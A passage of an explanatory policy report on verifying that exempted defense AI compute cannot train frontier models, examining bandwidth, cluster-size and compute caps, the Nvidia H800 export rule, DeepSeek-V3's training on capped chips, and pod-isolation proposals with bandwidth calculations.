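# Hardware capability limits as verification for exempted defense AI compute

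## Why defense computers would be exempted, and what a capped machine is

Hardware capability limits are restrictions on what a computer can do, whatever software its owner runs. In AI governance, they are a proposed way to check that a state is keeping an agreement to limit the training of advanced AI models, even when some of its computers do classified work. Inspectors would confirm that those computers are too slow, too small or too weakly connected to train such a model, but would not look at what they run. Such a limit is a cap, and a machine with one in force is a capped machine.

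Militaries use the same kind of chips that companies use to train the most capable AI models. Those training runs need many thousands of accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's GPUs that do the arithmetic of AI models very fast. A military that uses AI to sort satellite images or translate intercepted messages needs accelerators too. The obvious way to tell the two uses apart is to examine the workload. But a state that accepts a training limit for its companies might still refuse to let an adversary's inspectors near programs that show what its satellites can see or whose messages it can read. If negotiators respond by exempting defense computers outright, the state could use those computers for the training that the agreement forbids. The exempted pool is the set of chips that an agreement lets military and intelligence bodies run without showing their workloads. The question is what else,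 if anything, a verifier can check about it.

### Exemptions in existing AI law

AI laws usually exempt military uses. Under *Article 2 Scope*, the European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold, deployed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by an army or a private contractor. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, changed other paragraphs of the article but not that one. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, excluded national defence entirely from its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024). The convention also lets states exempt activities that protect their national security interests, provided the states respect international law and their own democratic institutions.

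The official reasons concern who has authority over defense. Recital 24 of the AI Act bases the exclusion partly on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to the member states. The European Commission (2025) traces the convention's defense exclusion to the Council of Europe's founding Statute. Neither reason is a finding that military AI is harmless. A commentary on Verfassungsblog, a legal blog, notes that national security is hard to separate from ordinary public security and that the EU's exclusion took shape only in the final stage of negotiations.

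A defense exemption weakens a limit on training more than it weakens a law about products. If an army buys a flawed recruitment tool, the law still protects civilians elsewhere, but a model trained in an exempt building is as capable as one trained anywhere else. The EU exemption also depends on purpose, which a verifier cannot check without permission to see the workload.

### A draft agreement and its thresholds

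The most detailed treaty text that addresses this problem comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that regards AI far beyond human ability as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a pact, led jointly by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades.

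The draft measures training in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation on a number with a fractional part. It measures hardware in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 accelerator, or 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. States would have 120 days to declare every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and move it into a facility open to monitoring. They would keep a register of each cluster's location, chip types, quantities and connecting links, and update it at least every 90 days. The same rules would apply to any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, whatever its speed. Chips in different places would count as one cluster if the links between their enclosures carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if their owner networks them to work on a task together.

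The two sets of numbers are consistent. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at 8-bit precision and doing useful work half the time, would need about a week to reach the lowest training threshold and two years to reach the highest. The other times below use the same assumptions.

| Training computation | Status under the draft | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Larger runs need approval from inspectors | 7.3 days |
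| 10^23 FLOP | Ceiling on post-training, including any further training of models older than the agreement | 73 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ceiling on all training runs | 2 years |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Largest run with a public estimate | about 1,000 years |

The last row shows how far the ceiling is below current practice. The figure comes from Epoch AI, a research institute, and is for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Developers seldom publish the number for their newest models, but if that trend has held, the largest runs of 2026 have probably passed 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the draft's ceiling.

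Clusters have grown to match. Epoch AI estimates that the Anthropic-Amazon data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, has roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity, and a capital cost of $35 billion. By November 2026, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee was larger. Epoch AI estimated then that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia had 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, which would be at least about 50,000 H100-equivalents. Under the draft's efficiency assumptions, New Carlisle could do 10^24 FLOP in 24 minutes. A defense cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents, small by these standards, would need 28 hours, so an unconditional exemption would be a significant loophole.

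Scher and colleagues do not grant defense computers an exemption. Their draft allows verification methods to differ by site, so sensitive facilities could have more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors. In their commentary, they accept that militaries and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, but maintain that someone must verify that those data centers are not doing dangerous work. They also concede that other states may see the lighter treatment as unfair. If no method gives enough assurance, the draft requires the owner to switch the chips off and inspectors to confirm that they stay off.

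A military that refuses workload checks must either keep its chips powered off or accept a restriction that makes the forbidden use impractical. The draft permits such restrictions, including limits on the bandwidth between chips, but it does not work out how a pool of defense chips would operate under them.

### Why large training runs need fast links

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. To train the model, a computer feeds it a batch of data, usually text split into short pieces called tokens, and measures the error in its predictions. The computer then calculates what small change to each weight would reduce the error. The full list of these corrections is the gradient. The computer adjusts the weights and starts on the next batch. A large training run may repeat this cycle a hundred thousand times or more. Inference means using the finished model to produce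 outputs, with the weights fixed.

By a common approximation, training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND floating-point operations (FLOP). For each token, each weight requires two operations to make the prediction and four to compute the gradient. Inference only makes predictions, so it takes about 2N operations per token. A training run of 10^24 FLOP could train a model of 100 billion weights on about 1.7 trillion tokens.

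No single chip can do this in a useful time, so engineers divide the work, and they do so in three ways at once.

- In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes different data. After every batch the groups must combine their gradients, or the copies will drift apart.
- In pipeline parallelism, each chip or server holds a few consecutive layers of the model. Intermediate results pass forward from one to the next, and corrections pass back. The traffic is lighter, though chips sit idle while they wait for their neighbours.
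- In tensor parallelism, several chips share the arithmetic inside one layer. They must exchange partial results at every layer, for every batch, so engineers usually keep such chips in the same server or rack, where the links are fastest.

Rough arithmetic shows how much a slow link delays training. A model with a trillion weights has a gradient of a trillion numbers, or two terabytes at two bytes each. Sending one copy of that gradient over a single link of 25 gigabits a second takes almost eleven minutes. Over a run of 100,000 steps, sending alone takes about two years. On a link a hundred times as fast, it takes about a week. Real systems spread the traffic over many links and send while they compute, so these numbers indicate only the scale of the problem. They also assume that the machines exchange a full gradient at every step. In low-communication training, separated machines instead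 share updates rarely and in compressed form, and much of the case for or against bandwidth caps depends on how well these methods work.

Inference sends far less data over the network than training does. Once a model fits on a handful of chips, that group receives requests and returns answers, each perhaps a few kilobytes of text. A second copy of the model can serve other users without exchanging anything with the first. A military could therefore run a very large inference service on many small groups of chips with poor connections between them. A cap is meant to exploit this difference between inference and training.

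The gap has narrowed because developers now do much of their training by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to success. The draft agreement counts this as training, but generating the attempts is inference, which weakly connected machines can do well, and only the updates to the weights need the fast links.

### Three caps

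A bandwidth cap limits how fast data can move. In the version that matters most for defense computers, the owner divides the accelerators into pods, small groups with fast links inside and slow links out. The inter-pod limit is the highest data rate allowed between a pod and anything outside it. On the draft's efficiency assumptions, 1,000 H100s working together for a year could put about 3 × 10^25 FLOP into one model, thirty times the ceiling. If the same chips sit in pods of 16 that cannot cooperate, no model can get more than about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in that year, half the ceiling. Adding more pods does not raise that maximum, but only if the pods really cannot cooperate.

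A cap on cluster size limits how many accelerators a group may contain and how much memory they may have. It covers memory because training needs much more of it than inference does. The usual training methods need about 16 bytes per weight to store the weight itself, its gradient and running averages of past gradients, plus more memory for intermediate results. Inference can use just one byte per weight. Sixteen H100s, with 1,280 gigabytes of memory, could therefore hold the training state of a model with at most 80 billion weights, but could run inference on one with more than a trillion. An owner can partly get around this limit by storing some of the training state in ordinary server memory, though this slows training. Scher and colleagues consider memory less important than operations per second, and include it in their definition of a cluster mainly to hinder illicit training across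 several sites.

The third approach is to limit total operations. A meter or an expiring licence in the chip would allow a fixed amount of computation, after which the chip would stop until someone renewed the allowance. This approach has the advantage of making no assumption about networks. If the whole pool is allowed less than 10^24 FLOP, better communication methods cannot raise that total. The allowance must apply to the pool as well as to each chip, or an owner could combine thousands of small allowances in one run. Inference also counts against the allowance. With a model of 100 billion weights, 10^24 FLOP is enough to process about five trillion tokens of input and output, which is a great deal for a staff of analysts but perhaps not much for automated systems that read sensor data around the clock.

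### What inspectors would see

Checking workloads gives more direct evidence. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper mostly by RAND Corporation researchers, that much of the task is the same whatever the rule. The verifier finds out which models, data and code a computer used, then runs tests on them. The verifier can then establish how much computation went into a model, or whether it passed a safety evaluation. But models, data and code are also what an intelligence agency most wants to hide.

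Technology might ease the conflict. Baker and colleagues describe security features inside chips that log what the chip does, taps that record traffic between chips, and sensors that compare power use with the declared work. Mutually trusted equipment would analyse the records and pass on only a verdict. Much of this does not yet exist in a form that would withstand a determined state, and according to the working paper, the technical methods are likely to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress. The remaining methods are whistleblower programs, staff interviews and espionage. These are available sooner, but their reliability depends on how loyal the people involved are and how well they lie. They are also harder to use at military sites, which Scher and colleagues single out as a place where rivals may be unable to gather intelligence.

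A hardware inspector would count accelerators, identify their type, trace the cables, measure the links and check the seals, all without access to any program or file. An adversary would still learn where a facility is, how much computing it holds and something about how its owner has arranged it, and a military may strongly object to that. But the inspection would reveal capacity but not content, and arms control has precedents for this kind of bargain in converted bombers and submarine reactors.

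Unlike workload checks, which can show what a machine did, hardware checks can show only the most it could have done, and only for as long as the cap stayed in place between visits. They cannot rule out a training run small enough to fit under the cap, and they do not cover inference, so a military could use an existing model on a capped machine for any purpose. Neither kind of check can find undeclared data centers, and Baker and colleagues treat that search as a separate task. A state that caps its declared defense machines still has to convince others that it has no uncapped ones elsewhere.

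### Three tests

The proposals and precedents differ a great deal in technology, so it helps to put the same questions to each.

The slowdown factor is how many times longer a training run takes on capped machines than on uncapped ones, or how many times more chips it needs to finish in the same period. These measures can differ because extra chips bring extra communication and may not help much behind a slow link. A factor of ten turns a three-month run into one of two and a half years. A run that long may not be worthwhile, because better hardware and algorithms arrive while it is still going. Epoch AI has modelled the longest sensible training run on this basis. But the same progress also weakens the cap. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, a tenfold slowdown loses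 its effect on capability in a little over two years, unless the agreement also restrains research, as theirs would, or inspectors tighten the cap.

No cap is unbreakable when the adversary is a state with skilled engineers and physical possession of the machines. A cap's strength depends on how much money, time and risk of discovery defeating it would involve, and on how quickly the owner could restore full performance after expelling the inspectors. A setting that a technician can reverse in an afternoon gives other states almost no warning, while a missing component that only a foreign factory makes might give them a year. Once defeating the cap is harder than building a secret data center or diverting uncapped chips, a stronger cap adds little.

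A cap can also impair permitted work. It may slow answers, prevent large models from running at all, or hamper computing unrelated to AI, such as large physical simulations, which can also depend on fast links between chips. The exemption exists to protect this work, and a military that loses too much of it will refuse the capped machines or demand uncapped ones alongside them.

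## Nvidia's A800 and H800: a bandwidth cap set by export law

The United States has run the one large trial so far of a bandwidth cap on the links between AI chips, though for a different purpose. From October 2022 to November 2023, it let companies sell China AI chips with their full computing power, provided that the links between the chips were slow enough. The government wanted to hold back China's military use of AI but had trouble telling military buyers from civilian ones, so it restricted the hardware regardless of the buyer. Buyers could run whatever they liked on the chips.

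### A rule with two thresholds

The cap came from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The bureau is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. Its rule required a licence, which it would normally refuse, for any chip going to China that passed both of these thresholds:

- The chip can exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. This figure adds up both directions and leaves out traffic to memory.
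- The chip has a computing score of at least 4,800. The score is its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800.

The export limit was set just below Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. Based on the specifications in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), the A100 scores 4,992 and has links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second, while the newer H100 scores about 15,800 and has links of 900 gigabytes a second.

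A chip needed a licence only if it passed both thresholds, so Nvidia could keep selling by getting under either one. It slowed the links between chips because that matters only when several chips work on the same job, while slower arithmetic would have made the chips worse at everything.

The rule covered any chip that was "programmable to have" the faster rate, so a manufacturer could not have complied by slowing the chip with a software setting that the buyer could reverse. The bureau took the highest speed in the manufacturer's manual or brochure as the chip's speed, but a verifier dealing with a rival state would have to measure the speed of the links.

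### The chips and what buyers expected of them

Nvidia made the A800 as a substitute for the A100, and in March 2023 it announced the H800 as a substitute for the H100. Nvidia did not disclose the H800's performance, but Reuters saw a specification sheet that listed its link speed as 400 gigabytes a second, according to the Taipei Times (2023).

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) confirms that figure, reporting a cut from 900 to 400, a factor of 2.25. Its authors are engineers at DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company that became the best-known user of the H800. The paper's efficiency measurements imply that the chip's top speed on 16-bit numbers is about 988 trillion operations a second, almost the same as the H100's. Nvidia also reduced the H800's speed on 64-bit numbers. Many physical simulations need that precision but AI training does not, so a similar reduction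 in a defense computer would slow permitted work and do nothing to prevent training.

People in the industry expected little trouble from the slower links. Naveen Rao, who ran a company that helped customers train models on limited hardware, told Reuters that systems would be 10 to 30 percent slower and that software could work around this for perhaps ten years. An unnamed industry source said that doubling the length of a training run would raise its cost from $10 million to $20 million, which Alibaba or Baidu could afford. Tencent estimated that H800s would cut the time to train its largest model from 11 days to four, because they would replace older chips.

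Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, predicted that the gap between Chinese and unrestricted chips would grow quickly as training needs increased. He had a point, since the threshold was fixed and the best chips kept improving. According to Blablová and Rahman, the links of Nvidia's 2024 B200 run at 1,800 gigabytes a second, 4.5 times the H800's speed. But the government withdrew the threshold before the growing gap could have much effect.

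### How DeepSeek trained on capped chips

DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts. Each of these layers sends a token through eight of its 256 experts, plus a separate expert that all tokens share. The model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token.

This design greatly reduces the arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues put training at 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 405B, which uses all its weights for every token. But the design also creates traffic between chips, because the experts sit on different chips and each token's intermediate results have to travel to the right ones and back at layer after layer.

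DeepSeek used two kinds of link to carry this traffic. Inside a server of eight chips, each H800 could send 200 gigabytes a second to its neighbours (the figure of 400 counts both directions). Between servers, each chip could send 50 gigabytes a second through its own network card. According to Zhao and colleagues, each server had eight fast cards to make up for the slower links inside it. The export rule slowed the chip but did not stop the buyer from improving the network around it.

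The cap's clearest effect was that DeepSeek trained without tensor parallelism, because splitting single layers across chips was too inefficient on the slower links. Tensor parallelism also saves memory on each chip, so DeepSeek had to save memory in other ways. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek recalculated some intermediate results instead of storing them, and kept a running average of the weights in ordinary server memory. It divided the layers into 16 pipeline stages and spread the experts over groups of 64 chips in eight servers.

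That left heavy traffic between servers. Moving the data took about as long as the arithmetic, so chips that waited for each transfer to finish would have been idle half the time. DeepSeek dealt with this in several ways.

- It limited how far tokens could travel. A token's eight experts might sit in eight different servers, which would mean eight trips across the network. DeepSeek made the model choose experts in at most four servers. The token crosses the network once for each server, and the faster links inside pass it on to the right chips. This halves the traffic in the worst case.
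- It sent tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which halved the data on the outward trip. The results came back in 16 bits because the model needed the accuracy.
- It wrote a new schedule, DualPipe, that pairs the forward pass of one small batch with the backward pass of another. While the data for one is in transit, the chips do arithmetic for the other. This hid nearly all the transfer time.
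- It wrote its own communication code. This had a price, because up to 20 of the processing blocks in each chip moved data during training when they could have been calculating.

The cap on the H800 was the reason for only part of this work. The slowest part of the system was the network between servers, which Nvidia's cut did not affect, so an owner of H100s with the same network cards would have faced much the same problem. The links inside a server were four times as fast as those between servers on the H800, and would have been nine times as fast on an H100.

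### What the capped chips achieved

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. The main training run covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.664 million chip-hours, or 54 days. Later stages brought the total to 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million, excluding the cost of earlier research and trial runs. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* ranks the finished model above other open models and about level with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were leading commercial models at the time.

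At 250 billion operations a token, the main run used about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. This is nearly four times the ceiling on all training in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, and the cluster would have passed that ceiling after about 15 days. The run was small by 2026 standards, using less than one percent of the compute estimated for Grok 4. But a military allowed to keep 2,000 chips like these because their links were slow could still have exceeded the ceiling.

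DeepSeek did not report a matching run on H100s, so its papers do not give a slowdown factor. They do show that its H800s were busy, each averaging 432 trillion useful operations a second, or 43.7 percent of its top speed on 16-bit numbers. That percentage somewhat overstates how fully the chips were used, because DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, for which the theoretical top speed is twice as high.

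The number of chips seems to have limited DeepSeek more than the links between them did. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could connect 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the actual cluster to just over 2,000. They do not name the constraints. At the same efficiency, a cluster of 16,384 chips would have performed 10^24 FLOP in less than two days.

Slow links can also limit inference, according to their paper. They calculate that a model like DeepSeek-V3, with its experts on separate chips linked at 50 gigabytes a second, could give each user at most 67 tokens a second. With links of 900 gigabytes a second in each direction, as in Nvidia's racks of 72 chips, the limit would be about 1,200. These figures are theoretical, and real systems are slower. Still, a pod with slow internal links would be poorly suited to running a large mixture-of-experts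 model quickly.

### Why the government dropped the bandwidth threshold

The US government had lost confidence in the bandwidth test more than a year before DeepSeek-V3 appeared. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced that interconnect bandwidth would no longer help to decide which chips needed a licence. It cited public comments, recent technical developments and its own analysis of how the first rule had worked. The text of the new rule, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), gives a more specific reason. The bureau had learned that some chips outside the 2022 thresholds offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. (One of its replies to comments in the same document still describes the bandwidth test as retained, but the new criteria do not include it.)

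Under the new rule, a computing score of 4,800 or more was enough by itself to require a licence. That covered the H800, which scored more than three times as high, and, narrowly, the A800. To cover smaller chips, the bureau also required a licence for any chip with a score of at least 1,600 and a performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, of at least 5.92. Without this test, the bureau explained, a company could buy a larger number of small chips and combine them to match the power of restricted ones. For some chips below these levels, sellers could instead notify the bureau and wait up to 25 days for an answer.

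The new rule could not affect chips already in China. Tencent had a stock of H800s and planned to reserve them for training while moving as much inference as it could to weaker chips, according to BusinessLIVE's *Tencent has Nvidia AI chip stockpile but is now looking local* (2023). A verifier would want capped machines to be used for inference rather than training. Tencent's plan also suggests that an agreement should let inspectors tighten the cap on machines they have already approved, because the first estimate of a safe level may be wrong.

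American export policy has since returned to using bandwidth as a criterion, this time including memory bandwidth. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, stayed within the 2023 limits because it had much less computing power. As Blablová and Rahman recount, the government imposed a licence requirement on the H20 in April 2025, and in July Nvidia announced that it would receive licences to resume sales. Nvidia had told investors in April that the requirement also applied to any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. In January 2026 the bureau agreed to consider licences case by case for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, with ceilings on both memory bandwidth and the computing score.

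Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip reads its own memory, and it matters most for inference. Limits on memory bandwidth make sense for a government that wants to restrict a rival's use of AI in general, but they would not suit an exempted pool, whose owners are supposed to be free to run models.

The bureau also tried to regulate whole clusters. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world and based licensing decisions partly on how much computing power the buyer would receive. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the government announced that it would withdraw the rule.

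### The same problem with older computers

The worry about buyers who combine small machines goes back to the 1990s, when the United States limited exports of fast computers. The rules measured performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and applied to each computer separately. From January 1996, civilian buyers in China, Russia, India and several dozen other countries could import machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, while the limit for military buyers was 2,000.

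Computers improved so fast that the government had to keep raising these limits. By August 2000 the limit was 28,000 for both kinds of buyer. In January 2002 the president announced an increase from 85,000 to 190,000, according to *Export Controls* (2002), a review by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress. The new civilian limit was 27 times what it had been six years earlier.

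Higher limits did not solve the main problem. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the controls ineffective because they covered individual machines, and a foreign buyer could link many permitted machines into one powerful system. Advisers to the Commerce Department had reported in May 1999 that clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the president set the following year. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, warned that ignoring this gave "a false sense of security". One Indian computer center, already on an American list of buyers who might divert technology to weapons programs, was advertising its own cluster design.

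Experts at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster of linked machines was harder to run than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. But people in China and India had the skills, and a government with a weapons program can pay for the labour. A few months later, GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) criticised a further relaxation of the limits. By then the White House had acknowledged that clusters were spreading, but it had not examined all the military uses of computers at the new level.

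A limit on each machine has little effect if the owner may connect as many machines as he likes. DeepSeek, for example, used network cards to connect its machines. An inter-pod limit is meant to address this by restricting the connections an owner would need to combine machines.

### How mild the H800's cut was

The H800's slower links could never have held training back very much. Suppose each step of a training run needs C seconds of arithmetic and M seconds of data transfer. If the links become k times slower and the chips cannot do both at once, the step takes C + kM seconds, which is less than k times the original C + M. For the H800, k is 2.25, so even a company that changed nothing about its software would have needed less than 2.25 times as long to finish the same run. Rao's estimate of a 10 to 30 percent slowdown is well within that bound.

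The limits proposed for verification differ in size from the export cap. The table takes the earlier example of a two-terabyte gradient sent over a single connection and adds the links inside and between servers, and only the ratios matter.

| Connection | Speed in one direction | Time to send two terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| H100 link inside a server | 450 gigabytes a second | 4.4 seconds |
| H800 link inside a server | 200 gigabytes a second | 10 seconds |
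| One of DeepSeek's network cards | 50 gigabytes a second | 40 seconds |
| Level at which the draft agreement treats separate enclosures as one cluster | 25 gigabits a second (about 3 gigabytes) | almost 11 minutes |

The last row is a total for everything that leaves an enclosure, whereas the eight network cards in each of DeepSeek's servers had a combined speed of 3,200 gigabits a second. The draft's level is 128 times lower, and one proposed inter-pod limit, 1 megabit a second, is more than three million times lower. At 1 megabit a second, the two terabytes would take about six months to transfer.

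DeepSeek's methods would not have worked under cuts on this scale. Its transfers already took about as long as its arithmetic, which was the most that DualPipe could hide. If the links between servers had been a thousand times slower and everything else had stayed the same, the 54-day run would have taken about 150 years. Restricting the choice of experts and sending 8-bit numbers each at most halved part of the traffic. To train under a thousandfold cut, DeepSeek would have needed to send hundreds of times less data, so its machines could no longer have exchanged results at every layer and every step.

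## Small groups of chips cut off from each other: the calculation and the first tests

The export rule cut the H800's links by a little more than half. A limit that stops training but still allows inference has to be far tighter. Scher and Thiergart (2024) calculated how tight in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and their example is the source of the inter-pod limit of 1 megabit a second. Both were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the draft agreement a year later.

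### From fixed sets to network equipment

The idea began as a way of manufacturing chips that Kulp and colleagues at RAND described in 2024. In a "fixed set", the maker links a small number of accelerators tightly to each other, and the buyer cannot easily connect them to any others. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a later proposal for American export policy, lists selling chips in fixed sets as one way to make them less useful to anyone who takes them to a restricted region or uses them for a prohibited purpose.

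Fixed sets don't limit the accelerators that armies and companies already own. Scher and Thiergart therefore put the limit in the cables and switches around the chip rather than in the chip itself. A data center can fit this slower equipment to its existing machines, and they judged that the equipment would take less than two years to develop. But inspectors have to enter the building, first to confirm that the slow equipment is the only connection out of each pod, and then periodically to confirm that it still is.

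Equipment that is easy to fit is also easy to remove, and Scher and Thiergart see some benefit in this because the owner could restore the fast links without buying new chips if large training runs ever became safe. But a government that left the agreement could do the same, and they cite the American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal as an example of a change in domestic politics ending a commitment. With fixed sets, the government would have to rework the accelerators or buy new ones, so other states would probably have more warning.

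The draft agreement adopts the retrofitted version. Article VII lets the agreement's technical body restrict "the bandwidth and latency between different chips", or between chips and the rest of the data center, to separate permitted inference from prohibited training. (Latency is the delay before data arrive.) The same paragraph allows limits on arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and the precision of the numbers a chip works with, but it sets no values for any of these. Scher and colleagues say in their commentary that low-bandwidth cables would leave chips able to do inference but not training "using the algorithms of 2025". To preserve that limit, their Article VIII would restrict research on training methods that spread the work over many sites.

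### The calculation for Llama 3.1 405B

Scher and Thiergart based their example on Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, because Meta had published unusually full details of how it trained and ran the model. For most of the training, each copy of the model occupied 128 H100s, so Scher and Thiergart set the pod size at 128. Inference needs fewer chips. Around ten were enough to hold the best models of the time, but larger groups run them more efficiently.

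They first estimated what data parallelism needs, with every pod sending out its gradient and receiving the average after each batch. At two bytes per weight, Llama's gradient is about 810 gigabytes. Each batch took 6.2 seconds, so a pod needs

810 gigabytes ÷ 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 gigabytes a second in each direction.

Inference needs only the text. Llama has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and 17 bits are enough to say which one is meant. Meta reported that 16 chips could read about 5,000 tokens of input a second. A pod of 128 would read about 40,000, which comes to

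40,000 tokens × 17 bits ÷ 8 ≈ 85 kilobytes a second.

Output needs less bandwidth, about 17 kilobytes a second, because a model generates text more slowly than it processes input. Ordinary training therefore moves about 1.5 million times as much data as inference on the same chips.

Scher and Thiergart assumed that a host that wanted to cheat would use low-communication training, in which pods exchange updates a hundred times less often than in ordinary training and compress them a hundredfold. They took the two savings from separate experiments and multiplied them, which they call imprecise and a large source of error. Each pod would then exchange about 8 gigabytes every 620 seconds, or 13.1 megabytes a second.

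The limit has to fall between 85 kilobytes and 13.1 megabytes a second. The chosen limit is 125 kilobytes (1 megabit) a second in each direction. At that rate, an exchange of updates that should take about ten minutes would take 18 hours, and the run would be about a hundred times slower. Without the assumed savings, a single exchange would take 75 days.

Ordinary network cables can't replace purpose-built equipment because they usually carry at least 1,000 megabits a second, and Scher and Thiergart point to an experiment that trained a small model efficiently over links of 500 megabits a second. A 5G phone can reach about that speed, so they also want shielding around each pod to block hidden radios.

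### What one pod can do alone

Meta's run used about 128 pods. With a hundredfold slowdown, they would together accomplish little more than one pod training alone. A tighter limit would therefore gain almost nothing, because the host could always train in a single pod.

The size of the pod determines how large a model the host can train. Under the draft agreement's efficiency assumptions, 128 H100s would reach the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about three months, but would need about 125 years for a run on the scale of Grok 4. Pods of this size could therefore prevent frontier training at 2025 levels, but they could not enforce the draft's much lower ceiling. That would require pods closer to the 16 H100s that the draft uses to define a cluster. Scher and Thiergart, aware of this tension, wanted pods large enough for efficient inference but not much larger, and they expected that inspectors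 would have to revise both the size and the speed limit as methods changed.

### The pipeline case

The calculation above covers only data parallelism. A host could instead use pipeline parallelism, putting a few layers of one very large model in each pod, and never exchange gradients for the whole model. In Llama, each layer passes 16,384 numbers per token to the next. That is about 15,000 times as much data as the token itself, much less than the ratio of 1.5 million for gradients.

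Scher and Thiergart imagined a host that says it is running inference on 128 pods but is training one model, 128 times as deep as Llama, across all of them. They assumed the host had designed the model for slow links, with only 5,000 numbers passing between layers for each token. At two bytes a number, a link of 125 kilobytes a second carries 12.5 tokens a second. They then allowed for a hundredfold improvement from compression and similar methods, which gives 1,250 tokens a second. Meta's cluster trained Llama on 2.6 million tokens a second, about 2,000 times as many.

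That comparison overstates the effect of the cap, because the imagined model is much larger than Llama. If each pod holds as many weights as Llama has, the whole model has about 52 trillion weights, and each token takes 128 times as much arithmetic as it does in Llama. Even with fast links, the same chips could process only about 20,000 tokens a second. The slowdown is therefore about sixteenfold when measured in operations, and the run would pass 10^24 FLOP in a month.

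The pipeline could break a rule written in FLOP and still produce a poor model, because the model would train on too few tokens for its size. At 1,250 tokens a second, it would train on about 39 billion tokens in a year, fewer than one for every thousand weights. By comparison, a model of 100 billion weights that used up the draft's whole ceiling would train on about 17 tokens for each weight. This shortfall may shrink, though. Scher and Thiergart warn that new designs could compress the intermediate results much further, and that these results grow more slowly than the model does.

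Article VII's reference to latency is useful because a limit on both bandwidth and latency would hinder both data parallelism and pipelining. Delays have little effect on data parallelism, because the pods communicate only twice per batch, but a pipeline has to pass results along constantly.

### Loading a model through a slow link

A pod has to receive a model's weights before it can run the model. Llama's weights take up as much space as its gradient, so sending them at 1 megabit a second would also take 75 days. A military that replaced its model every few months would spend much of the year waiting for new weights to arrive.

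Scher and Thiergart proposed a physical switch that sets the pod's connection to either 1 megabit a second or a normal data-center speed, such as 400 gigabits a second. The host could use the fast position perhaps once every 48 hours, and inspectors or cameras could see which position the switch was in. At 400 gigabits a second, Llama would load in about 16 seconds.

Pods could also exchange gradients while the switch is in the fast position. One opening every two days is much less often than the assumed low-communication run needs, since its pods exchange updates about every ten minutes. But whether that is rare enough depends on how long pods can train separately and still combine their results, which research on low-communication training keeps extending. The length of each opening matters too. A few minutes would be enough to load a model, but a switch that stayed open for hours would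 allow many exchanges. Scher and Thiergart left these details to later work.

Separate limits on inbound and outbound data would add another safeguard. Loading a model moves data only into the pod, while training across pods also has to move updates out. If the switch opened only the inward path, the pod could load a new model in seconds, but training updates would still have to leave at 1 megabit a second. Scher and Thiergart also suggest separate limits, but their reason is that some kinds of inference send out very little data.

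### The test on two servers

For a year and a half, the proposal was supported only by calculations. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) then tested it on real machines in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the draft agreement, supervised their work as part of a research program. They rented two servers, each with two Nvidia A100s, joined by a 100-gigabit-a-second Ethernet link. On each server they installed a small program that counted the traffic and sent the figures to a database, and they set an alarm for traffic above 1 megabyte a second. That is eight times the limit in the Llama example, which was 1 megabit a second.

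They ran three kinds of work.

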